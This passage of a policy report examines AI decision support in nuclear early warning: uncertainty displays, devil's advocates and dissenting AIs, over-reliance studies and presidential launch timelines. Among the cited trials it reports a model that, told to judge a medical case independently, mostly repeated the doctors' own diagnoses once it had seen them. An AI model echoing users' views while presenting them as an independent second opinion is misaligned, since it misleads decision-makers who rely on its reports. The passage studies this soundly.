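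AI summaries could make the loss harder to notice. In *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, Nias, Aryal and colleagues had people rate 240 language-model outputs from decision-support scenarios, including how to respond to an approaching ship. Average ratings for plausibility and for how easily someone could act on the output were between 3.4 and 4.2 out of 5, but the average for showing the grounds of the advice was 2.4. The raters agreed poorly with one another, so these figures are rough. Still, a commander in a crisis should not receive advice that is easy to act on but hard to trace.

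The practical remedy is to attach fixed fields to the estimate showing the number of independent sources, the missing confirmation and the next check. Staff could add to these fields but not delete them. Evaluators can test this in an exercise by asking the most senior participant which sensor has not reported. If that person does not know, the caveat was lost, even if the original display included it.

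### Paralysis and deterrence

The strongest practical objection is that a leader who sees this much uncertainty may freeze during a real attack. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people felt less confident in their decisions when a forecast showed its uncertainty. But their confidence was not significantly related to how well they performed, and people who feel less sure can still decide. Nurse scheduling is also very different from nuclear war, and no published experiment appears to have tested whether such displays paralyse a national leader.

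The display can reduce the risk by separating doubt about the attack from doubt about the next step. At 5%, officials are very unsure that an attack is under way, but under the illustrative thresholds they should start bomber engines without hesitation. They would be right to hesitate before launching on that evidence. The objection is stronger when the evidence is near a threshold and waiting would close off an option. Hiding the doubt would then speed up the decision, but whoever hid it would be making part of the decision for the leader.

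The deterrence argument is that an adversary might strike if it believed that doubt would delay retaliation. The adversary might even create ambiguous signals to exploit the delay. The argument is most plausible for a state that depends on launching its missiles before they are destroyed, while a state with submarines that can survive an attack has less to fear. A government can also keep the details of the display secret.

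Overconfident warnings could also damage deterrence. Warren and colleagues found that people lost more trust when a wrong answer had carried a high confidence rating, and Dreslin and Baweja cite research in which trust fell less after an AI's failure if the AI had disclosed its uncertainty. If a warning system reports an attack with 98% confidence on several occasions when there is none, decision-makers may not believe it during a real attack.

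## Organising challenge to the leading assessment

A display that shows which confirmation is missing helps only if someone looks for that confirmation. People in a conference under pressure can settle on the first plausible explanation and stop searching. Structured challenge requires named people or tools to argue against the leading assessment before action, which makes someone responsible for searching further. The leading assessment may be that an attack is under way or that the alarm is false, and either can be wrong.

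Designers can choose from six main procedures. The times are rough estimates for a warning centre.

| Procedure | Who does it | Steps | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human estimate first | Each duty officer | Read the direct feeds, record an estimate and one reason, then open the AI's assessment | Under a minute with a short form |
| Devil's advocate | An officer named at the start of the shift | Give the best case against the assessment and name a check that could settle it. The commander must reply | A few minutes |
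| Standing red team | A separate staff with its own access to the data | Study past alarms and the software's weaknesses, write challenges in advance, keep a member on every shift | Months beforehand, a few minutes in a crisis |
| Imagined failure | Everyone at the conference or planning meeting | Assume the decision ended in disaster, write down causes separately, compare them, change the plan | 10 to 30 minutes |
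| Analysis of competing hypotheses | Intelligence analysts | List the explanations, rate each piece of evidence against each one, favour the explanation with the least evidence against it | Hours |
| Dissenting AI | A separate developer builds it, and an officer presents its case | Read the sensors independently, look for harmless explanations, name a check for each | Seconds to run, minutes to consider |

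### Recording a human estimate first

The best recent evidence for this procedure comes from an experiment with 240 trainee teachers, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026). The experiment randomly assigned them to three groups. One group chose a teaching plan and a reason for it before seeing an AI's recommendation, another saw the recommendation first, and the third had no AI. Six of the 12 recommendations were right, and the other six contained a plausible error.

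| | Own judgement first | AI first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the wrong advice in full | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 65.2% | 66.2% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice first did worse than people with no AI, while those who judged first did about as well as people with no AI. Judging first reduced the number of errors, but people who judged first were almost as confident in their wrong answers (63% on average) as those who saw the advice first (65%).

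The benefit depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the trial, judging first raised accuracy by 16 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by one point when the AI was right. If these estimates are right, judging first would improve overall accuracy if the AI were wrong in more than about 6% of cases. The one-point loss could easily be due to chance, but the trial was too small to rule out a loss of roughly 12 points.

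*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 70 American doctors worked on difficult cases with a version of GPT-4 designed to compare its diagnoses with theirs. Assessing the cases before consulting the AI gave doctors no overall advantage. Those who consulted the AI first scored 85% and those who consulted it second scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group did better by about 9 points. The AI's own scores were at least as high as the doctors', so its early advice was usually good, whereas half of the advice in Yan's trial was bad. Warning software would probably be right most of the time in routine use, but the procedure is meant for the rare occasion when it is wrong.

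Doctors who went first also took longer. They spent 723 seconds on a case instead of 631 when Everett and colleagues excluded those who had not followed the instructions. A president with three to seven minutes could not spare the extra minute and a half, but a duty officer recording one number and one reason would need much less time.

The same trial exposed a fault that designers could easily reproduce. Doctors who went first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The AI was instructed to analyse the case independently, but its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when it had not seen them. Warning software should therefore finish its assessment without access to the officer's estimate, because the officer may otherwise mistake a repetition of that estimate for a second opinion.

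Recording an estimate is one kind of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and Malaya (2021) tested three such designs on 199 people. The designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations of the AI's advice did, but they mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports that forcing also made people rely less on correct advice, so they did no better than people without AI. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a trial with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric judgements of violence risk.

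The case for recording an estimate first is good but not conclusive. The step takes little effort, and even if it doesn't improve anyone's judgement, the record is useful for checking later whether the software changed an officer's mind.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

A devil's advocate is easy to appoint, but everyone knows that the advocate may not believe the argument. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether this matters. Each participant considered a compensation case and read arguments that seemed to come from other participants but were written by the experimenters. Two of the supposed participants agreed with the real one that compensation should be low. In some groups, another argued for high compensation, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate,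 and the wording was the same in both cases.

In one experiment, participants' lists of their thoughts about a case showed that a devil's advocate had mainly prompted them to think of more support for the view they already held. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that people cannot really argue with someone who is pretending. A sincere dissenter can help even when mistaken, because one open disagreement frees others to speak. In another experiment, with 201 employees and managers in groups of three, sincere disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to prevent one-sided searches for information. Neither result shows how often the groups reached the right decision.

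Assigned dissent may still have some value. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared it with dialectical inquiry, in which a group debates a plan against a rival plan built on opposite assumptions. Among 25 groups working on a complex planning task, those with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than those using dialectical inquiry, but took longer. Every group used one method or the other, so the experiment cannot show that either is better than ordinary discussion.

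A commander can look for an officer who already disagrees with the leading assessment, since sincere dissent cannot be ordered. If officers have recorded separate estimates, the officer whose estimate is furthest from the leading view can present the case against it. An officer who put the chance of attack at 10% when everyone else put it at 60% would be arguing for something they believe. If everyone agrees, the commander can fall back on the appointed advocate. Either way, the officer who presents the opposing case needs protection from the consequences of dissenting, and this protection should be set out when responsibility is assigned.

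A standing red team can also produce sincere dissenters, because its members study different material and may reach different conclusions. In peacetime they can look for inputs that cause the software to make errors and write the questions a duty officer should ask. The experiments on dissent lasted minutes or hours, so they are weak evidence about a team that works together for years. Over those years, the team's objections could become as predictable as a devil's advocate's, and colleagues could learn to discount them.

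### Language models as devil's advocates

A language model can raise objections with no career at stake. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested one in online discussions within 138 groups of three strangers. Each group had to choose the best of three job candidates. Every member held some facts that the others lacked, so they had to pool them to identify the best candidate. The model summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when the group agreed too quickly. It did not have the facts about the candidates.

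In a study by Córdova and colleagues, 56.5% of groups with an AI model unanimously chose the right candidate, compared with 32.6% of groups without one. The result was identical whether the model addressed the whole group or messaged members privately. The study did not test the model's three functions separately, so it is unclear how much the devil's advocacy contributed. Groups with the model were also much more likely to vote unanimously. Since only unanimous votes counted as correct, some of the gain may have come from better coordination rather than better judgement. Córdova and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a similar tool increased information sharing without reliably improving accuracy.

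The results were less encouraging when one participant was junior to the rest. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, put 96 people into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior" who preferred a different option. In one condition, a model questioned the emerging consensus after every eight messages, and juniors' satisfaction with the process rose from 3.8 to 4.9. Yet across the experiment about 80% of decisions followed the seniors' preference. The tasks had no correct answer, so the experiment cannot show whether the seniors should have given way.

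A nuclear warning conference has features of both experiments. Command posts hold different facts, as participants did in the hiring task, and comparing those facts in June 1980 helped to expose the false data. A model could prompt the conference to check which post has not yet reported what its direct feed shows, without needing access to the sensor data. But a conference also has a strict hierarchy, and a model's prompts are unlikely to overcome that.

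The model should also intervene rarely. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) proposes, but does not test, the idea that too much challenge overloads a group and makes its decisions worse. In the hiring experiment, the model intervened only when a separate check rated an intervention as useful. This approach suits a short conference better than an objection after every eight messages.

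### Imagined failure and competing hypotheses

In a premortem, people imagine that a decision has already failed, which makes it acceptable for them to criticise a plan they support. The closest test with AI is *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, a 2026 trial of prompts for people writing with AI. Participants found a "what if" prompt more helpful, but a prompt to check the AI's assumptions reduced over-reliance more consistently, without adding mental effort, so a premortem might also feel more useful than it is.

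In a nuclear crisis, the exercise could also make officials more afraid. If they imagine only that they waited and the missiles landed, they will find more reasons to launch. Half of them should imagine that failure, and the other half should imagine launching in response to a false alarm. The exercise takes too long for a missile warning, so it belongs in planning or in the slow part of a crisis.

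Analysis of competing hypotheses is a standard technique in American and British intelligence. Analysts draw a table with explanations as columns and evidence as rows, and mark whether each item is consistent with each explanation. They then favour the explanation with the least evidence against it, however much evidence supports the others. This is meant to stop them from collecting support for an explanation they already prefer.

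In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) tested the technique of that name on 50 British analysts. Half were trained in it for half a day before the experiment, and the others were not trained until afterwards. All had to work out which of four tribes a captured man belonged to, using the size of each tribe and 12 facts about him.

| What analysts did | Trained | Untrained |
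| --- | --- | --- |
| Identified all 12 facts as relevant | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how well each fact separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' sizes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Chose the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The training made analysts more thorough with the evidence but no more accurate. Many skipped steps, and only one applied the scoring rule consistently. The technique has no step for using base rates, which in this experiment were the sizes of the tribes. The trained analysts' probabilities were less coherent and marginally less accurate. In an earlier trial of 24 people, which Dhami and colleagues review, the technique reduced confirmation bias in novices but not in people with experience of analysis.

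Neglecting base rates would be especially dangerous in nuclear warning. A satellite alert is consistent with both an attack and sunlight on clouds, so the two explanations would tie in the table. Yet at the illustrative base rate used earlier, a single alert still leaves a harmless cause about ten times as probable as an attack. A warning centre could keep the useful list of rival explanations and replace the scoring rule with likelihood ratios and an explicit base rate. Even then, the full analysis suits questions about an adversary's intentions over several days and is too slow for an incoming missile.

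### An AI that argues against an attack

In *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, Sankaran (2019) proposes an algorithm that could generate arguments that no launch is happening, even amid overwhelming fear of an attack. Its developers would train it on past false alarms, and it would check an alert from several angles. Sankaran reasons that warning systems already process data quickly, and that people prevented disaster in the past by offering another explanation.

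His two examples are Petrov and Leonard Perroots, an American general who recommended against raising US readiness during a NATO exercise in 1983, while parts of the Soviet forces were moving to an unusual level of alert. A presidential advisory board later called this "a fortuitous, if ill-informed, decision". Perroots reached a good result without good information, so an algorithm could learn little from his case.

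The training data would be a serious problem. Few false alarms are well documented, and those of 1979, 1980 and 1983 had unrelated causes. An algorithm trained only on false alarms would have no attacks to compare them with and could learn to classify every warning as false. Simulated attacks would only partly solve this. The proposal is more convincing as a set of automated checks, such as whether a test program is running, whether the command posts' numbers match and whether the sun's position could cause a reflection.

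If an AI argues against every warning, its objection is not evidence of a false alarm, because it would also object during a real attack. Only the facts it cites can justify a change of mind. If an AI reports a harmless explanation only when it finds a good one, its result is evidence whether or not it finds one. Suppose it finds one in 90% of false alarms and 10% of real attacks, and its errors are independent of the sensors'. If two independent alerts have raised belief in an attack to 91%, a harmless explanation should lower it to about 52%, and failure to find one should raise it to about 99%. An AI built to encourage restraint could therefore also strengthen the case for launching, and officials would need to know its error rates to judge by how much.

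### The European Leadership Network workshop

The most directly relevant exercise on nuclear decisions came from the European Leadership Network, a group of past, present and future European leaders. Pogrebna and Paul reported on it in February 2026. The participants included former military advisers, strategic analysts, behavioural scientists and technology developers from Europe, North America and Australia. They used a prototype computer simulation of a nuclear crisis, and every group went through the same crisis three times in the same order:

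- In the first round, groups had diplomatic options, intelligence updates and their own discussions.
- The second round added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption.
- The third round kept these and added AI-based warnings about bias. The warnings recommended no course of action. Before each group discussed a decision, they marked the points where bias could enter.

Participants then compared the results of the rounds and discussed where bias had appeared and whether the warnings had helped. They identified seven biases:

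- an illusion of control over escalation
- an assumption that the adversary acts in bad faith
- a belief that only one's own side is defensive
- misperception of ambiguous signals
- groupthink and deference to authority
- overconfidence
- worst-case thinking

Participants trusted the simulation's decision-support tool selectively. When the tool agreed with a group, people took its output as reassurance. "It confirmed what we were already thinking," one said. When it contradicted them, groups were more likely to set its output aside than to explore it. Few identified when users would stop to ask about a model's assumptions or how they would detect an error. Some participants said the tool had given them confidence, while others complained that they did not know what it was optimising for. Participants also thought that clear graphics could make its output seem more credible and urgent.

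People who spoke confidently or seemed to have technical expertise gained authority, even in these informal groups. Many groups disagreed vigorously, but participants thought that reopening a provisional consensus carried a social penalty. They also worried about under-reacting. One suggested that fear of being remembered as hesitant leads leaders to set diplomatic options aside.

Pogrebna and Paul conclude that AI can strengthen or weaken bias depending on how people use it. The workshop makes this plausible but cannot establish that the warnings had any effect. Participants had been through the crisis twice by the third round, so any improvement could have come from practice, and no comparison group played that round without warnings. The organisers had also asked participants to look for bias, which may have changed how they behaved in every round. The report gives neither the number of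 participants nor the results of each round, and many of the comments are opinions about what real leaders would do. A fair test would give the warnings to only some groups, chosen at random, and use a new crisis each time.

### How challenge fails

Observers in an exercise can look for four common failures.

| Failure | What happens | What an observer would see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ritual objection | The challenger repeats an objection that everyone expects | The same words in every exercise, and nobody opens another display or makes a call |
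| Deference to rank | People drop their doubts once a senior officer has spoken | Varied written estimates, followed by spoken ones that match the commander's |
| Shared blind spot | Two AIs misread the same event | Agreement on test cases designed to fool one of them |
| False reassurance | People become surer because the assessment survived a weak challenge | Confidence rises although no new evidence has arrived |

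A decision process can keep objections from becoming a formality by requiring challengers to name a check each time and by recording the result. For example, merely saying that the satellite could be wrong changes nothing, but asking the other command post whether its direct feed shows a launch can settle the matter in seconds.

Having an AI voice people's objections for them is a poor way to reduce deference. In another condition of their experiment, Lee and colleagues let juniors send objections privately to the model, which reworded them and posted them as its own. Juniors wrote somewhat more but felt less safe, and their satisfaction fell to 2.9, below the level without AI. Some seniors dismissed the messages because they seemed to come from an AI. One said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." In a warning centre, the most junior officer should speak first, under their own name,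 before the commander gives a view.

A second answer from the same AI does little to help people correct its mistakes. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Showing people the model's top two answers helped them when the model was right but not meaningfully when it was wrong. This pattern did not appear when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers.

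Two separately built AIs can also fail together, as the earlier figures on correlated errors suggest. They therefore need different training data and direct access to the sensors, and neither should see the other's conclusion. Adding more AIs may also create social pressure. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment with 50 prediction tasks, weighs the accuracy of advice from several AIs against people's tendency to conform to the majority.

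False reassurance is the hardest failure to notice because everyone involved feels the process has worked. Almost all the doctors in the diagnostic trial said the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their diagnoses. Yet among those who first assessed the case themselves, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases after they consulted the AI. The juniors who liked the AI's counterarguments were also more satisfied with decisions that mostly went against them. A review should therefore count the checks a challenge produced and ignore how satisfied people were with it.

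### The risk of delaying recognition of a real attack

A procedure that makes people doubt false warnings could also make them doubt a true one. The finding that cognitive forcing reduced reliance on correct advice supports this worry. An adversary could also exploit a dissenting AI by timing an attack to resemble a known false alarm, for example by launching when sunlight is likely to reflect off clouds. Resemblance to past false alarms should therefore never be enough to dismiss a warning without a check by another sensor.

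The harm from a delay depends on the step. Officers should be able to take reversible steps to protect their forces without waiting for a challenge. In the earlier example, one alert raised belief in an attack to 9%. If the dissenting AI described above found a harmless explanation, belief would fall to just over 1%, which would still justify starting bomber engines under the illustrative thresholds. After two alerts, such an explanation would lower belief to 52%, still well above the 20% needed to disperse forces.

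Launching is different because it is irreversible. If a mistaken launch is 1,000 times as bad as a missed justified one, the illustrative ratio used here, preventing one mistaken launch outweighs missing several hundred justified ones. A government that relies on vulnerable missiles may reject that ratio and will find the objection more persuasive. Sankaran gives missile flight times of eight to 35 minutes, so a two-minute challenge would use a quarter of the shortest flight. Challenge should therefore take place while officers are already waiting for sensor data, within a time limit based on the crisis schedule.

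Designers can also reduce the risk by having challengers argue against the leading assessment whichever way it points. If the leading assessment is that an alarm is false, the challenger should argue that the attack is real. Exercises should include scenarios in which the attack is real, so that evaluators can measure how long participants take to recognise it. In September 1983, a challenger in Petrov's bunker could have pointed out that the empty radar screens did not yet rule out an attack.

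## Fitting the process into the minutes available

Challenge and confirmation take time, and a missile attack allows very little. The official timings are secret. Blair, a critic of launch under attack, gives the most detailed public reconstruction in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019). The reconstruction covers an attack by land-based Russian missiles.

| Step | Minutes after launch |
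| --- | --- |
| Satellites detect the rocket motors | 1 |
| Warning teams report their first confidence level | 4 |
| The president and any reachable advisers join a call | 4 to 9 |
| Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the strike options | 9 to 10 |
| Ground radars detect the missiles | 10 to 15 |
| The president deliberates | 10 to 17 |
| The president gives an order and proves their identity | 17 to 17.5 |
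| The Pentagon sends the order and crews authenticate it | 18 to 22 |
| American silo missiles launch | 22 to 27 |
| Russian warheads begin to land | 27 to 30 |

The president has about seven minutes to deliberate, and radar data may arrive at the start of that time or with two minutes left. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe the same order of detection in the current system. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King’s Weapons*, points out that a president could also decide before the radar data arrives.

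Other estimates of the president's time range from two minutes to twelve. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two or three minutes at best. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) reports analysts' estimates of less than ten, and Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, quote a maximum of twelve. The time available depends heavily on how long the launch takes. Blair's timeline has ten minutes between the president's decision and the last silo missile leaving. But Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, wrote that all 400 missiles could be launched within five minutes of the order. A launch that took five minutes instead of ten would raise the president's time from seven minutes to twelve.

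Submarine-launched missiles could arrive in about 15 minutes. If the silo-based missiles need five minutes to launch and get clear, the president must decide by minute 10. If they need ten, the deadline is minute 5, one minute after the first confidence report. Blair wrote that Strategic Command may cut its briefing to 30 seconds in some situations.

The worst case for decision time is a submarine missile on a depressed trajectory, which is lower and faster than usual. The CIA (1982) saw no Soviet programme to develop this and thought existing missiles would need extensive modification. But Gronlund and Wright (1992) calculated in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs* that existing American and former Soviet missiles could attack bomber bases this way from up to about 2,000 kilometres away. The flight would take about as long as launching a silo missile, leaving no time for a decision. Hitting hardened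 targets such as silos would require a manoeuvring warhead, so the shortest attacks threaten bombers and command posts more than the silo missiles that launching under attack is meant to save.

### One ambiguous warning, minute by minute

In the earlier example, a satellite reports five heat sources over one missile field, with an apparent launch at 02:30. The second column below fits the process for this case into a 30-minute flight. The third assumes similar heat sources at sea and a 15-minute flight. All the timings are illustrative, and nobody has published a test of such a schedule.

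| Step | Minutes, 30-minute flight | Minutes, 15-minute flight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite detects the heat sources, and the AI starts work out of the officers' sight | 1 | 1 |
| Duty officers record their own estimate from the direct feed | 1 to 3, with a reason | 1 to 2, a number only |
| AI output appears | 3 | 2 |
| The centre reports upward, naming the missing confirmation, and crews start bomber engines | 4 | 3 |
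| Challenge | 4 to 7, a harmless explanation and a comparison between command posts | 3 to 4, one question written in advance |
| The president joins and hears the evidence, but no strike options | 7 to 10 | 4 to 5 |
| Confirmation check by radar | 10 to 15 | 5 to 8 |
| Decision | After the radar result, by 17 | After the radar result, by 10 |

The challenge in the longer schedule falls within the wait for radar, so it uses no decision time. The challenger has to be an officer on shift, because advisers may not join the call in time. Blair reported that they often failed to do so in exercises and real incidents, and that sometimes none joined, which left the president alone on the call with the head of Strategic Command.

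If working radars detect nothing when an attack should be visible, the crews can stand down. Using the earlier figures, even a radar detection would leave the chance of attack at about 83%, well below the illustrative launch threshold. So this warning ends without a launch whatever the radars detect, unless further independent evidence arrives by minute 17.

When the time halves, the schedule loses the officers' reasons first, then the comparison between command posts, most of the advisers, and any real discussion of what a strike would do. The officers' first estimate should stay because it takes seconds, and the radar check should stay because it can change the odds more than anything else in the schedule. If radar has not reported by minute 10, the designer has to give up either the check or the option of launching silo missiles, and should give up the launch option.

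### Whether AI buys time

General Cotton said in 2024 that AI can give leaders more "decision space", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Messmer (2025) also thinks AI in early warning could give leaders more time to decide and de-escalate, but she warns of false positives and scarce data on nuclear crises.

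In Blair's timeline, three minutes pass between detection and the first confidence report, so even instant analysis could save at most three minutes at that stage. Getting the president and advisers on the line takes up to five more minutes, and that depends mostly on telephones and people. Software also cannot help a radar detect a missile that is still below its horizon.

The minutes AI saves come before the radar evidence arrives, so it matters how people use them. If the centre can report at minute 2 instead of minute 4, and each later step also moves up by two minutes, the president hears the strike options at minute 7, when radar cannot yet have detected anything. The president gains two minutes to think if the deadline stays at minute 17, but decides earlier and on less evidence than before if staff press for an answer as soon as the briefing ends.

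Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, doubt that AI would save any time. They argue that high average accuracy does not show that a particular alert is right, and that AI can make mistakes a person would easily avoid. Someone therefore has to verify the output, which is slow when the software is opaque and may use up the time saved. They give no timings. Their objection is hard to answer for a 15-minute flight, but weaker for a 30-minute one because officers can verify the output while they wait for radar.

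Participants at the Federation of American Scientists workshop worried that AI analysis could encourage quicker decisions and so leave leaders with less time. Military officials tend to value speed for its own sake. Major General Neuman called speed "probably the most critical thing" AI offers nuclear command, Trevithick reports. Cotton's aim of producing strike options within minutes would shorten the wait before a president can act, which may or may not give the president more time to think.

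China may value speed more. Richter and Tom cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, which found that the Chinese writers, unlike American military analysts, worried mainly about missed detections. They also report that a director at a Rocket Force research academy won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control. Neither fact shows what China's launch rules are, but an organisation with those priorities would probably use any saved minutes to react sooner.

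### Keeping the saved minutes for deliberation

A **fixed hold point** is a time before which a given step may not happen. The American process has a convenient place for one. Knight-Boyle distinguishes the emergency conference, held to discuss the threat, from the nuclear decision conference, which begins once the president wants to discuss strike options. A rule could keep the second conference from starting until there has been time for radar data to arrive. In Blair's timeline, the president hears about the threat and the options in the same one-minute briefing, which makes choosing a strike seem like the natural next step. However, a president with sole authority can ignore the rule, so it mainly restrains the staff.

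**Requiring a second sensor** makes the decision depend on evidence instead of the clock. Dual phenomenology does not ensure this, because in Blair's timeline medium or high confidence from the first report is enough to bring in the president, before radar can have detected anything. The requirement would have to apply to the launch recommendation as well as to the warning assessment. Richter and Tom add that operators short of time may accept a confident fused output in place of agreement between two separate systems. The rule should therefore name the two feeds that must agree and exclude the fused output.

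**A default of not launching** applies when the checks are incomplete at the deadline. General Lee Butler, a former head of American strategic forces whom Blair quotes, described "a system structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch". Under the default, a staff officer who reaches minute 17 without radar confirmation tells the president that the option has lapsed. An adversary could exploit this by blinding the radars before a real attack, in which case the silo missiles would probably stay in the ground. A government can accept this risk only if it trusts its other forces to retaliate.

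**Preparation** allows some of the work to be done before a crisis. Planners draft the strike options years ahead and update them constantly. After President Carter complained that the book of options was too dense, they cut it to a short menu. The questions a president should ask have received less attention, at least in public. A card could list a few of them, such as which sensor has not reported, when it will, and what the country loses by waiting until then. The menu should also include waiting as an option and show which forces would survive if the president chose it.

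General Robert Kehler, who ran Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle in an interview that he held exercises on scenarios outside the planning guidance so that his staff could practise reacting to something they had not foreseen. Presidents need that practice more than staff do. The workshop participants were less worried about AI output that people can validate without time pressure, so AI is easier to justify for drafting these questions and scenarios than for the warning itself.

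Preparation is the only one of the four that leaves deterrence intact and works as well for a 15-minute missile flight as for a longer one. But it doesn't help if staff rush the president anyway. A designer who could add only one rule to preparation should choose the default, because it determines what happens when every other step has run late.

### Doing without launch under attack

The process has to fit into these few minutes only to preserve the option of launching under attack. In Blair's timeline, American submarines begin to fire at minute 35, after Russian warheads have started to land, so they do not need a decision by minute 17. Bombers can take off without an order to attack, so only the silo missiles need a decision by then. A government that stopped relying on launch under attack could let its leader wait for detonations before deciding.

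American policy already allows a president to wait before retaliating. Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that a president may "ride out" an attack, and that the Biden administration said in 2022 that American forces do not depend on launching first. In 2013 the Obama administration told the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launch under attack while keeping the ability to do it. Yet Blair wrote in 2018 that exercises still featured "jamming", in which staff press the president to authorise retaliation at once. The option to wait is of little use unless exercises also practise it.

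Blair wanted to eliminate silo missiles and launch on warning and rely mainly on submarines, which can wait months for an order. Brown and Lewis would instead keep forces on alert but have the president require plans and exercises in which retaliation comes days later. They prefer this to physical "de-alerting", such as taking warheads off missiles. The Pentagon's 2010 review objected that in a crisis an adversary might strike before the other side had finished putting its warheads back.

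In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (2019), James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, proposes a middle course he calls "decide under attack". The president could order submarines, bombers and surviving silo missiles to retaliate after a delay of a few hours. The president would cancel the order if the warning proved false, and the forces would carry it out if the president died in a real attack. Winnefeld would keep the option of an immediate launch for when an attack is certain. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) extends his argument to warning systems that use machine learning, whose errors an operator may be unable to check in time.

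The delayed order makes retaliation the default, so if communications fail after a false alarm, the forces retaliate against an attack that never happened. Winnefeld considers the odds of this minuscule, because a false warning, a presidential order and the loss of command would have to coincide. That is reasonable if the failures are independent. But Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary might fake the warning and then cut communications, though they expect alternative channels to survive.

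How readily a president could use such an order depends on how reliably it can be recalled. On the cost ratio used earlier, and with the cost of a missed order unchanged, the belief needed to justify the order drops from 99.9% to 50% if recall fails once in 1,000 times, and to about 91% if it fails once in 100. The 83% belief that follows a radar detection would justify a delayed order in the first case but not in the second.

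Defenders of launch under attack reply that silo missiles are vulnerable, so launching may be the only way to use those that an attack would hit. They add that an adversary who expects the missiles to be launched has less reason to attack them. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations in which hundreds of the missiles survive a Russian first strike. They also cite an analysis in which the United States would have more warheads per remaining target after the strike, because many Russian silos would by then be empty. If these results are roughly right, waiting would still lead to a loss, but a far smaller one than the Cold War argument assumed. Winnefeld himself would keep the silo missiles, partly as insurance against a technical failure in the other forces.

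A more serious objection is that an attack could damage the command system. Surviving submarines are of no use if nobody with authority can reach them, and Winnefeld thinks it would be very difficult to get an executable decision from a successor. Airborne command posts exist to keep command working after such an attack. Blair accepted the problem and wanted to protect the command system before spending on new weapons. A government that wants more time to decide would probably gain far more from spending on that protection than on faster warning software, which can add three minutes at most.

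The evidence is thinnest on deterrence. Dumbacher says the military is unlikely to adopt "decide under attack" because of problems with deterrence (adversaries might doubt the response) and assurance (allies might doubt the protection). Air University's *America Needs a Dead Hand* argues that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles may leave the current system too slow for a considered decision. The threat from such weapons can equally support the opposite conclusion. Blair expected stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines to escape detection for their whole flight, and no launch procedure can be fast enough to respond to an undetected attack before it lands.

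The case for dropping the reliance is strong for a state with submarines at sea and a command system likely to survive. A state that doubts its command system would survive has more reason to hesitate. Either could still use early warning to move its leaders and get its bombers into the air, where an AI error would do much less harm because those steps are reversible.

### Crises that last for days

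Most paths to nuclear use would probably be slower. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that a president would most likely raise the subject during a crisis or a regional war with a nuclear adversary, perhaps one that had grown larger than anyone expected. During the days or weeks that Shanahan mentions, leaders would read and hear intelligence, much of which AI may have summarised. Over the whole crisis, those summaries may therefore matter more than the missile warning.

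The summaries also affect how people respond to a later warning. Knight-Boyle writes that the warning teams are more likely to alert the president if other intelligence corroborates the threat or the country is already in a crisis. If a week of slanted summaries had raised officials' estimate of the base rate from one in 1,000 to one in 100, the same radar detection in the worked example would give a 98% chance of attack instead of 83%.

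Dumbacher thinks the key AI risk to nuclear forces is that inaccurate information will enter intelligence or command systems, and adds that deepfakes could distort what leaders believe. Messmer's point about scarce data also applies, because a model trained on other crises may give a wrong reading of the signals in a nuclear one. In a slow crisis people have time to catch such errors, but no deadline requires them to check. Officials discovered that the report about the Chinese ship was false only after aircraft had taken off.

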